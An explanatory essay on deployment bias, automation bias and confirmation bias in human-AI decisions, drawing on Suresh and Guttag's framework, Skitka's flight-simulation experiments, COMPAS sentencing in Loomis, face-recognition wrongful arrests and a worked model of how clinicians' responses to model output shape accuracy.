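# Deployment bias in human-AI decisions: automation bias, confirmation bias and the evidence from clinics and courts

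## What deployment bias, automation bias and confirmation bias mean

Deployment bias is a mismatch between the problem a model's builders meant it to solve and the way people use it. For example, a hospital might build a risk score to help nurses decide which patients to phone first after they leave the emergency department. The score estimates the chance that a patient whom doctors sent home will come back within thirty days. The nurses call the patients with the highest scores first, and the scheme works well. But the score also appears on every screen, and during a crowded winter doctors start to look at it before they decide whom to admit.

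The model and its accuracy on its test data haven't changed, but it is now used for a different decision. The analysts trained the score on people whom doctors had judged fit to go home. Those records include hardly any patients with crushing chest pain, because doctors almost always admitted them, so the score means little for such a patient. Mistakes also have different consequences. A false positive (the model predicts a return that never happens) used to take up five minutes of a nurse's time on the phone, but now it takes up a bed. A false negative (the model predicts no return, but the patient comes back) used to mean a missed call, but now it may mean that a seriously ill person goes home.

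The definition of deployment bias comes from Harini Suresh and John Guttag, computer scientists at MIT. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) lists six points in a model's life cycle where harm can arise, and the revised version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021), lists seven. Suresh and Guttag objected to blaming "biased data" for everything. In their invented example, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and adding more records of women improves it. A co-worker whose hiring model underrates women also adds more data on women, but his model doesn't improve, because it learned from human ratings of candidates and the new ratings have the same bias.

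Six of the seven sources of bias arise before anyone uses the model. Historical bias occurs when accurate data describe an unjust world. Representation bias comes from having too few examples of some group, and measurement bias comes from using a poor proxy, such as arrests for crime. Aggregation bias comes from using a single model for groups that differ. Learning bias, added in 2021, comes from modelling choices that widen gaps in performance. Evaluation bias occurs when the benchmark does not resemble the people the model will be used on. Deployment bias comes last, so a developer who looks only at data and training will tend to miss it. The categories can overlap, and the man with chest pain is also a case of representation bias.

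### From a prediction to a decision

Suresh and Guttag also put the problem in symbols. A model *f* takes what the hospital knows about a patient, *x*, and returns a prediction. A separate function, *h*, uses that prediction and *z* to reach a decision, *d*. Here *z* is whatever else bears on the case, such as the nurse's impression, a free bed, a family at home or hospital policy. One can write this as *d* = *h*(*f*(*x*), *z*). But *h* usually stands for people and institutions, and nobody has a formula for how they decide.

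Developers test *f* by running it on records with known outcomes and computing a measure of quality, *E*, such as accuracy or the rate of false negatives. *E* does not depend on *h* or *z*, so two hospitals could install the same model, with the same *E*, and admit quite different patients.

Technical work often uses a simple rule to turn predictions into decisions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Zurich, also separates prediction from decision, and its simplest decision rule is to act only if the prediction exceeds a threshold τ. This is a fair description of a program that sends automatic reminders, but a poor one of how a tired doctor with four patients waiting makes decisions.

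In the 2019 version of their paper, Suresh and Guttag wrote that deployment bias arises where *h* does "not simply replicate the predictions" of the model and introduces unexpected behaviour. Read literally, that comes close to treating every override (a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation) as a fault, even when the doctor is right and the model wrong. The 2021 version drops the phrase about replication and keeps the unexpected behaviour. This wording is better, but unexpected behaviour can also improve decisions. People sometimes catch a model's errors, and then the real decisions are better than the test suggested.

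### The framing trap and the portability trap

Suresh and Guttag connect deployment bias with the "framing trap", which *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) defines as the failure to model the whole system over which a social goal such as fairness has to hold. The paper's example is a pretrial tool that scores the chance that a defendant will miss a court date. The tool produces a score, but the court decides whether to release the defendant without bail, release them on bail or detain them, and fairness depends on who gets which outcome.

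Suppose the tool comes with a guarantee that its cut-offs for low, medium and high risk will keep racial disparity in treatment below a certain percentage. The guarantee depends on judges following the cut-offs. One judge may defer to the score every time, another may ignore it, and a third may override it mainly for certain kinds of defendant. If judges follow the tool only some of the time, the effective cut-off moves and the guarantee weakens. If their overrides disadvantage one group, the guarantee may not hold at all. Selbst and colleagues conclude that designers have to define the system broadly enough to include the judge.

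Designers fall into the portability trap when they take a tool built for one social setting and apply it in another, where it misleads or does harm. Computer scientists value code that works anywhere, and a method for sorting cases into two classes looks equally suited to loan defaults, job applications and reoffending. Selbst and colleagues add that even two courts may differ too much for a tool to transfer well. They think statistical techniques for adapting a model to a new setting give limited help, because these techniques represent the setting only as a shift in the distribution of the data. Designers can fall into the framing trap even if their tool never leaves the court they made it for. But a designer who avoids that trap by building one court's judges and habits into her model cannot then use the model in another court.

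Deployment bias takes two forms, which require different evidence. One is off-label use, in which people apply a model to a decision that its developers neither designed nor validated it for. The hospital's doctors do this when they use a phone-call score to decide whom to admit, and so do courts that consult a reoffending score such as COMPAS when setting the length of a sentence. Off-label use can be identified without an experiment on human judgement, by comparing the question the model was trained to answer with the question its users need answered.

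In the other form, an untested human step, the model addresses the right question, but its developers tested it as if no human decision came between its output and the outcome. Suppose the nurses use the score only to decide whom to phone, as the analysts intended, but stop reading the notes of anyone with a low score, or skip patients who seemed cheerful when they left. Even if the predictions are accurate, some patients who need a call may not get one. Researchers can detect this only by studying the tool in use, as Stevenson did in 2018 with the risk assessment tools in Kentucky. A single tool can have both problems.

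Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, classify the misuse of a system as "usage bias" and attribute it to human subjectivity or to opaque interfaces that hinder responsible use. Suresh and Guttag's definition is wider, since a mismatch can arise even when every user behaves sensibly. For example, a careful doctor who admits patients by the phone-call score because her hospital tells her to has not misjudged the score.

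### Automation bias, from cockpits to clinics

When people do misjudge, the tendency researchers have studied most closely is automation bias, which means giving too much weight to automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The research began in aviation, where airlines had automated more and more of the work of flying to reduce human error. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier suspected that the new aids would cause new errors, because people would rely on the machine's cue instead of looking for themselves.

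In *Automation*, her final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice, either without checking it against other information or even though other information contradicts it.

One of her experiments measured both. Eighty students did a simplified flight simulation, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watching gauges, and pressing buttons as they passed points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told these students that the aid sometimes failed and that the other instruments never did. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six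 events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They led by about eleven on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, but its twelve failures cut that lead to about five. Overestimating the aid's reliability cannot explain their errors, because on average they guessed that it gave notice of about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94. The experiment is good evidence that an aid can cause both kinds of error. It is a poor guide to how often professionals make them, because the participants were students rather than pilots, no lives were at stake, and the joystick task took up most of their attention.

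In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review centred on attention, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together research on automation bias and a separate line of work on complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. In their account, automation bias leads to both omission and commission errors when the aid is imperfect.

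Researchers have not settled where complacency ends and automation bias begins. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tie automation bias to incorrect advice and treat missing advice as a matter of complacency, which leaves Skitka's omission errors outside automation bias. Some of this disagreement is only about names, but there is a real difference between a person who never looks at the gauge and one who looks at it and believes the machine anyway. Skitka raised both as possible explanations of commission errors. A reminder to check might help the person who never looks, but it would do little for someone who has already checked.

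Medical researchers adopted the aviation vocabulary when they began to study clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician advice, alerts or scores for a particular patient. If prescribing software fails to warn of a dangerous drug interaction and the doctor misses it, she has made an omission error. If the software proposes the wrong drug and she prescribes it, she has made a commission error. These terms fit medicine less well than aviation. Skitka's students had instruments they knew to be right, so following the aid against the instruments was plainly a mistake. A radiologist has an image, her training and the software's output, and any of them may mislead her, so agreeing with wrong advice once is not enough to show that she is biased.

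### Confirmation bias and some neighbouring ideas

Confirmation bias needs no machine. It is the habit of seeking, noticing or weighting evidence in favour of what one already believes. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may take a high pneumonia score as proof and dismiss a low one as a glitch. In automation bias the output gains weight because a machine produced it; in confirmation bias it gains weight because it agrees with the person who reads it. (Maghool and Ceravolo also use the term for prejudice that enters a system through its training data or through institutional practice, which is a problem upstream of the reader.)

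Automation bias and confirmation bias are usually hard to distinguish in a single case. If a doctor follows a wrong score that matched her hunch, either bias could be the cause. To separate them, an experimenter has to record her judgement before she sees the score, then compare how she responds to advice that agrees with it and advice that does not. Automation bias can lead a doctor to abandon a correct judgement, while confirmation bias is more likely to make her keep a mistaken one, because she dismisses correct advice that might have changed her mind. Following advice only when it fits a prior view or a stereotype is called selective adherence.

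Anchoring can look like automation bias or confirmation bias. It occurs when a first number or impression, whatever its source, pulls a later estimate toward it. A score of 80 can anchor a doctor, and so can a colleague's guess. Researchers can separate anchoring from automation bias by giving two groups the same number and telling one group it came from a machine and the other that it came from a person.

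Over-reliance means following advice that one should have rejected. People also make the opposite error, under-reliance, when they reject advice they should have followed. A study that counts only over-reliance will overrate a doctor who switches the software off, because she cannot make a commission error with advice she never sees.

A person who follows a reliable aid when it happens to be wrong is not necessarily biased. Suppose a doctor judges 80 of 100 cases correctly on her own, a program judges 94 correctly, and she cannot tell which cases the program gets wrong. If she always follows the program, she makes six errors instead of twenty. In an incident report, each of those six errors will look like excessive trust in the computer. Calling any of them automation bias would require finding evidence that was available to her and should have changed her mind, as the gauges should have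 for Skitka's students.

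## Documented cases of a model used for a task it was not built for

Off-label use is often documented, because developers state what their tools are for and court records show how people used them. The clearest examples come from American criminal justice, where judges have sentenced people using a score built for supervising offenders, and detectives have treated a facial recognition system's list of similar faces as an identification. A hospital algorithm that ranked patients by cost is harder to classify, as are chatbots that have no single purpose.

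### COMPAS at sentencing

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, scores people on their risk of committing further crimes. Three scales, each running from one to ten, cover reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. A ten puts the person in the riskiest tenth of a comparison group. A separate assessment covers needs such as housing, work and drug treatment. Its developer, Northpointe, says in the field guide that COMPAS is for assessing "adult correctional populations" and informing decisions about placing offenders in the community. A probation officer might use it to decide which clients to see every week and which to send to drug treatment.

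Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012 and attached the scores to the presentence reports that judges read. Judge Scott Horne had one of these reports when he sentenced Eric Loomis in 2013. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) sets out the facts. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

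COMPAS put Loomis at high risk on all three scales. The presentence report carried a warning against using risk scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor cited Loomis's scores as sentencing factors anyway. Judge Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk tools, which suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed consecutive terms totaling six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

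A probation office wants to know how likely someone is to reoffend and what might prevent it. A sentencing judge also has to consider what the person deserves and what would deter others, and a forecast of reoffending has little bearing on either. According to the corrections department's own guidance, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. That score may justify supervising him closely, but it is a poor reason to punish him more, and a judge weighing blame might well treat his youth as grounds for leniency.

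Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, partly because Northpointe keeps its formula secret and he could not check it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the tool. Judges may use a score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the terms of probation. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also tell the judge that:

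- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
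- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The last of these is in effect an official notice of off-label use. The third reflects a then-recent dispute. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, found that among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 per cent of black defendants had been labelled higher risk, against 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe rejected the analysis.

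The court's restrictions are hard to apply. A judge may use the COMPAS score to help decide whether a defendant can live safely in the community, but not whether to send him to prison. For someone like Loomis, who faced either probation or prison, those are nearly the same question. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, but it is hard to tell from a sentencing transcript which a judge did.

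Horne later said that he would have passed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS and had used it to corroborate his own findings. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. But COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, which Horne had already cited as a separate reason. To that extent, the score was not independent corroboration. It could still reassure someone who had already settled on prison, which is how confirmation bias would work here. Horne may have been right that he would have passed the same sentence anyway, but he had no way to test it.

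In another Wisconsin case, reported by ProPublica, the judge said the score had affected the sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. Judge James Babler saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison. On appeal, Zilly's lawyer called Tim Brennan, one of the creators of COMPAS, who testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. Babler cut the term to eighteen months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS.

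Defenders of the practice reply that judges predict reoffending with or without a tool, and that without one they rely on intuition. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made this argument, and said that more complete information helps a judge fit the sentence to the individual. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, the Wisconsin Department of Justice said in its *Brief in Opposition* (2017) that the sentencing court had considered the assessment but had not based the sentence on it. The federal government also advised against taking the case, partly because Wisconsin had approved COMPAS "for narrow purposes only", according to a summary by the Wisconsin State Public Defender, *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017). The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

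Northpointe's position also changed. Brennan testified in Zilly's case that he had wanted to stay away from the courts but had "gradually softened". *Connecting the Dots* (Brennan and Ilarraza, 2015), a paper on sentencing written for Northpointe, put length of sentence first in a list of decisions that risk and needs assessments should inform. It also described COMPAS as explicitly designed to meet state laws that require validated assessments at sentencing. So COMPAS was not originally built for sentencing, but Northpointe was selling it for that use a year before the Loomis ruling.

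A company can change a product's stated purpose without testing it for the new one, so it is safer to check what the evidence covers. New York had studied COMPAS on probationers and found it 71 per cent accurate at predicting reoffending. That result does not show whether judges who see the scores pass better sentences. Using a risk tool at sentencing is not always off-label, however. *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article in the journal *Judicature*, describes a tool that Virginia developed to help judges divert low-risk drug and property offenders from prison.

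### Face recognition as identification

Police use face recognition to search for an unknown suspect's face in a large collection of photographs of known people. The software returns the faces most similar to the suspect's, usually with a similarity score. Police policies commonly treat a result as an investigative lead, meaning a reason to look into someone. A detective uses the software for a task it was not built for when he or she treats the most similar face in the database as an identification of the suspect.

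The difference matters more as the database grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons. A search against ten million faces should then produce

(1 / 1,000,000) × 10,000,000 = 10 false candidates.

If the culprit's photograph is in the database and the software finds it, he is one of about eleven candidates. Before anyone weighs the similarity scores or other evidence, each candidate has roughly a one in eleven chance of being the culprit. If his photograph isn't there, all of the roughly ten candidates are innocent. The calculation assumes a constant error rate, which a blurred or shadowed image could raise considerably. A "93 per cent match" does not mean a 93 per cent chance of guilt, because that chance also depends on how many faces the police searched and whether the culprit's was among them.

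A false match can also lead a witness to identify the wrong person. Suppose a detective puts the candidate's photograph in a line-up. Out of millions of people, he is among those who most resemble the culprit. The other people in the line-up were chosen for their likeness to him, so they will tend to resemble the culprit less. A witness who picks the closest face may therefore pick him even though he is innocent. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) makes this argument in a lawsuit quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The identification seems to corroborate the match, but both are based on the same resemblance.

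That lawsuit concerns Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. He lived about 300 miles away. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) sets out the allegations. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen, and an investigator ran a facial recognition search with the grainy pictures. Police reported a 93 per cent match. The restaurant's manager had recognised the suspect as a regular customer, and licence plate readers had not picked up Dillon's vehicles in the area. The suspect had also collected an advance order, but according to the suit, police never asked for the ordering or payment records. Prosecutors dropped the charge after Dillon's lawyer produced evidence that he had been at work that day.

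The complaint, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, accuses the officers of having "built a case to confirm" the match and of leaving evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. If this is true, automation bias may explain why they believed the match, and confirmation bias may explain why they kept believing it. Davis Vanguard's *Federal Lawsuit Challenges Florida Police Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026) reports that the ACLU cites automation bias. But a complaint gives one side's account, and poor police work could have left the same record even if the officers had no particular trust in the software.

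Face recognition flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85 per cent match for the person who sold a stolen car to a man in Jacksonville in April 2025. Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and his time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The magazine Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a photo line-up.

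The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which ran the searches in both cases, replied that face recognition is one tool among many and that it would be wrong to assume it decided Richardson's arrest. It declined to comment on Dillon's lawsuit. The sheriff, T.K. Waters, had said of Dillon's case that he would throw out of his office anyone who offered a face recognition hit as probable cause. In effect, they are claiming that police had enough other evidence. In Richardson's case, that claim is weak if the line-up was the only other evidence, because a line-up built around a lookalike adds much less than it appears to.

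Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent about six months in jail after her arrest in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, her suit alleges that a Fargo detective sought a warrant based on a face recognition match without corroborating it. Fargo police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a post by CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition.

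In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar suit go ahead. Police in the city of Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and he later showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often shields officials from such suits. The judge did not decide whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

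According to Osorio's complaint, his local police department's policy already allowed face recognition to be used only for leads, and Lipps's complaint cites similar rules in North Dakota. If they are right, these written limits did not prevent the arrests. Similarly, the prosecutor in Loomis's case used the scores in argument despite the warning in the presentence report.

### A cost forecast used to rank need

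American health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined its use at a large academic hospital, where patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration.

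Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same algorithm score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic conditions. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Predicted cost therefore understated how much care Black patients needed. The researchers estimated that removing the difference in health between Black and white patients with the same score would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

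People often cite this case as a model used for the wrong task. Whether it counts as deployment bias depends on what the developer was trying to predict, even if the code, scores and patients are identical. Suresh and Guttag write *Y* for what a developer wants to know and *Y′* for its measurable stand-in. If the developer wanted to predict need and chose cost as a stand-in, the error lies in the step from *Y* to *Y′*, which is measurement bias. If the developer wanted to forecast cost for budgeting and a hospital then used the forecasts to rank need, the error lies in *h*, the step from prediction to decision, which is deployment bias.

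Measurement bias fits the facts better than deployment bias, since the algorithm was a commercial product for selecting patients and the hospital used it to select patients. Predicting cost can make sense, because expensive patients are often very ill and an insurer may openly want to find those whose future bills it could reduce. The algorithm might have been well matched to that purpose. The problem came from treating a forecast of spending as a ranking of who most needed help.

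One way to detect both kinds of error is to imagine a perfect model. Even a perfect forecast of cost would have ranked many sick Black patients too low, so better accuracy could not have solved the problem. The remedy depends on the kind of error. A developer can correct measurement bias by training on a different target, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that a target combining health with cost greatly reduced the disparity. If a user has applied a sound budgeting tool to patients' needs, the user has to stop or find another tool. COMPAS has both problems, since it uses arrests to stand in for crimes and courts use it to set sentences.

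### Models with no single task

The term "off-label" comes from medicine. A regulator approves a drug for certain conditions, and a doctor who prescribes it for another is using it off-label, often legally and sometimes with good reason. A general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has no list of approved uses. Its developers train it to respond usefully on almost any subject. A doctor can ask the same model to shorten a discharge letter, translate it, or advise whether the patient should go home.

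In July 2025, two federal judges in the United States withdrew rulings that contained serious factual and legal errors. They explained the errors in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, without permission and against the policy of his chambers. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order by compiling information from the court's docket. Both chambers issued the drafts before the usual review.

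Companies advertise such tools for research and drafting, so it is hard to say that either tool was used for something its makers had ruled out. The intern's use was off-label in one sense, because it broke the rules of the chambers. But an institution can permit a use that nobody has tested, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone has validated the model for the task. In Wingate's chambers, that would have meant checking how often the tool misstated the record and how many of its mistakes the clerks and the judge then caught.

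For a general-purpose model, "built for" has to mean "tested for", and the test has to cover the particular task, instructions, documents and person checking the result. A high mark in a medical examination does not show that a model gives good advice on discharging patients. By this standard, nearly every use of a language model is off-label, including rewording an email. This matters less for the email, because the person who asked for it can judge the result by reading it. A judge has to check the docket to find out whether a quotation in a draft is false, just as Skitka's students had to check their gauges.

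### What the cases leave out

These cases do not show how common the problem is. The ACLU has counted at least fifteen people whom American police have arrested since 2019 after false face recognition matches, but calculating a rate would require the total number of arrests that followed a match. For comparison, one would also need to know how often witnesses pick the wrong person when no software is involved.

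The count of fifteen may be far too low. Dillon and Richardson both had work records showing they were somewhere else, but someone who was at home alone that night might have pleaded guilty and never been counted. Successful uses are also easy to miss. If a detective checks a match, finds that the man was 300 miles away and drops the lead, nobody has a reason to sue. Cases involving COMPAS are even harder to count, because a judge can be influenced by a score without mentioning it, or mention one that made no difference to the sentence.

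## Why a model's accuracy does not carry over to the decision

Suppose a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays is right 90 per cent of the time, and a doctor working without it is right 80 per cent of the time. If the doctor sees the program's answers and then makes the final decision, these two figures are not enough to predict how often she will be right, because that depends on what she does with the program's answers, including the wrong ones.

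### The accuracy of a doctor with a model

Call the model's accuracy *a*. Let *r* be the doctor's accuracy on the X-rays that the model gets right, and *w* her accuracy on those it gets wrong. The model is either right or wrong on every X-ray, so her overall accuracy with its help is

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*.

Suppose a doctor accepts a share *r* = 0.96 of the model's correct readings and catches a share *w* = 0.30 of its mistakes. If the model reads 900 of 1,000 X-rays correctly, she accepts 864 of those readings and wrongly rejects 36. She also catches 30 of the model's 100 mistakes, so she makes 894 correct decisions, an accuracy of 0.894. The same calculation applies however she makes her decisions.

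She does much better than she would alone but slightly worse than the model, because she rejects 36 of its correct readings and catches only 30 of its 100 mistakes. To beat the model, she would have to catch more than 36 mistakes, which means a *w* above 0.36.

Now suppose a children's hospital starts using the program, which its developers tested only on adults. In this off-label use, the program's accuracy falls to 70 per cent. The doctors there are also right 80 per cent of the time on their own, and they treat the program's answers as the first doctor did, so *r* and *w* stay the same.

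| Out of 1,000 X-rays | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 900 | 700 |
| Doctor also right on these | 864 | 672 |
| Model wrong | 100 | 300 |
| Doctor right on these | 30 | 90 |
| Doctor right in total, with the model | 894 | 762 |
| Doctor right in total, without the model | 800 | 800 |

At the children's hospital, the program makes the doctors worse. The break-even point is the value of *a* at which the formula gives 0.80:

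*a* = (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.96 − 0.30) = 0.758.

If the program is right less than 75.8 per cent of the time, these doctors should switch it off. They still do better than the program, which would get only 700 X-rays right by itself, so a researcher who compared them only with the program would conclude that human review was working well.

Suppose that doctors working alone would read 80 per cent of the X-rays correctly, both where the program is right and where it is wrong. The program then raises their accuracy by 16 percentage points where it is right and lowers it by 50 points where it is wrong. It is wrong on one in ten of the adults' X-rays, so the gain easily outweighs the loss, but it is wrong on three in ten of the children's, which makes the loss larger than the gain.

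A low *w* is not enough to show automation bias, because X-rays that the program misreads are often hard for doctors too. If the doctors would have read only 30 per cent of them correctly by themselves, the program's wrong answers did not make them less accurate. To find out whether they did, a researcher has to measure how well doctors read the same X-rays without the program.

Skitka's flight simulation gives a rough example with real people. Students with the aid were right about 94 per cent of the time when it worked and about 47 per cent when it failed, counting a student who ignored a wrong instruction as correct. Overall, they were right only slightly more often than the aid, which was right 88 times out of 100.

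The formula counts all errors equally. Suppose the 30 mistakes that the first doctor catches are cases of pneumonia that the program missed, and the 36 correct readings she rejects belong to healthy patients, who then get antibiotics they don't need. She is less accurate than the program, but most patients would prefer her decisions. The formula also leaves out time. A doctor who spends ten minutes checking each answer may catch more mistakes, but other patients have to wait.

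*r* and *w* also do not stay fixed for long. A doctor at the children's hospital who keeps finding mistakes will probably start to doubt the program, so she will catch more of its errors but may also reject more of its correct answers. At the first hospital, a doctor who has seen fifty correct answers in a row may stop looking closely, and *w* will fall. Measurements from the first month may therefore be a poor guide to the second year, even if the program and the patients stay the same.

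### Counting the same evidence twice

The formula shows how much a doctor's response to advice matters, but not why she responds as she does. Confirmation bias is one possible reason, and its effect is easiest to see with odds. Odds of 4:1 that a defendant will reoffend mean an 80 per cent chance. Updating the odds on new evidence means multiplying them by how many times more likely that evidence is if he will reoffend than if he won't.

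Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a defendant will reoffend. The case file lists several convictions, and a file like that is four times as common among people who reoffend as among people who don't, so her odds rise to 4:1, or 80 per cent. She then sees a high risk score, which a program has calculated from the same convictions. If she treats the score as new evidence of the same strength, she multiplies by four again and reaches 16:1, or 94 per cent. But she could have predicted a high score from the file, so the score adds no new evidence and her estimate should stay at 80 per cent.

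Judge Horne may have done something like this when he used COMPAS to corroborate his own view of Loomis. The mistake is easy to make because the score looks like a second opinion. A second doctor's agreement adds evidence if she examined the patient separately, but much less if she only read the first doctor's notes.

In practice, a score may add a little even when it uses only facts from the file, because the program may have learned from thousands of cases how much each fact matters. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, separate the information that judge and algorithm share from the information that only one of them has. Both may have a defendant's record, but the judge also hears his answers in court, and the algorithm also draws on a large database of past defendants. A judge who has already weighed the record should revise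 her estimate only for what the database adds. If that raises the odds of reoffending by half, she should move from 4:1 (80 per cent) to 6:1 (86 per cent), not to 94 per cent.

Confirmation bias can also make a judge give too little weight to a score that contradicts her. Suppose she puts the odds that a defendant will reoffend at 4:1, then receives a low risk score based on information she has not seen. If such a score is four times as common among people who don't reoffend as among those who do, she should divide her odds by four, which gives 1:1, or a 50 per cent chance. If she gives the score only half its weight, she divides by two instead (the square root of four, because evidence multiplies odds) and gets 2:1, or a 67 per cent chance.

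This habit can make people more confident when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the judge, again at 4:1, sees two independent scores of equal strength, one high and one low. The scores should cancel out and leave her at 4:1. If she counts the high score in full and the low one at half weight, she ends up at 8:1, or 89 per cent.

Some discounting is reasonable. A nurse who gets a temperature of 20 °C from a patient who is sitting up and chatting should suspect the thermometer, and a score that contradicts strong evidence may be a sign that someone has typed in the wrong birth date. Discounting becomes confirmation bias when a judge looks for typing errors only in scores she dislikes. Her *r* and *w* then depend on her first opinion. She readily accepts a correct score that matches that opinion and resists one that doesn't, but her average response to correct scores hides this difference.

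### Why a high risk does not settle what to do

Even a judge who weighed all the evidence perfectly would know only how likely a defendant was to reoffend, and would still have to decide what to do. A risk score usually estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes, but people often read a high score as a recommendation to intervene. Whether intervening makes sense depends on what it would change.

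Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, divide defendants into four groups according to what would happen if a judge released them without cash bail and what would happen if she required it:

- Safe defendants would not be rearrested under either decision.
- Preventable cases would be rearrested only if the judge released them without bail.
- Backlash cases would be rearrested only if she required bail. This might happen to a man who cannot pay, stays in jail and loses his job.
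- The remaining defendants, whom the paper calls "hopeless", would be rearrested under either decision.

A risk score estimates only whether a defendant would be rearrested if released without bail. It therefore cannot distinguish safe defendants from backlash cases, since neither would be rearrested, or preventable cases from hopeless ones, since both would be. Suppose two courts each have 100 defendants, whose average risk of rearrest if released without bail is 40 per cent.

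| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 45 |
| Preventable | 35 | 5 |
| Backlash | 10 | 15 |
| Hopeless | 5 | 35 |
| Rearrests if nobody has to pay bail | 40 | 40 |
| Rearrests if everybody has to pay bail | 15 | 50 |

Requiring bail cuts rearrests from 40 to 15 in Court A but raises them from 40 to 50 in Court B. A perfectly calibrated risk score would give both courts the same average, so a judge who moved from Court A to Court B could not tell from the score that bail now did more harm than good.

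The same problem arises in medicine. The patients most likely to die without intensive care may include some who would die even with it, and a somewhat healthier patient may gain more from the bed. As with the algorithm that predicted patients' costs, predicting the outcome more accurately would not solve this problem.

Nobody can see which group a defendant belongs to. If the judge requires bail and the defendant stays out of trouble, he may have been a preventable case or a safe one, and the judge never learns what he would have done without bail. This also makes *a* hard to measure in court, because nobody can check a prediction of rearrest without bail for the defendants who had to pay it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

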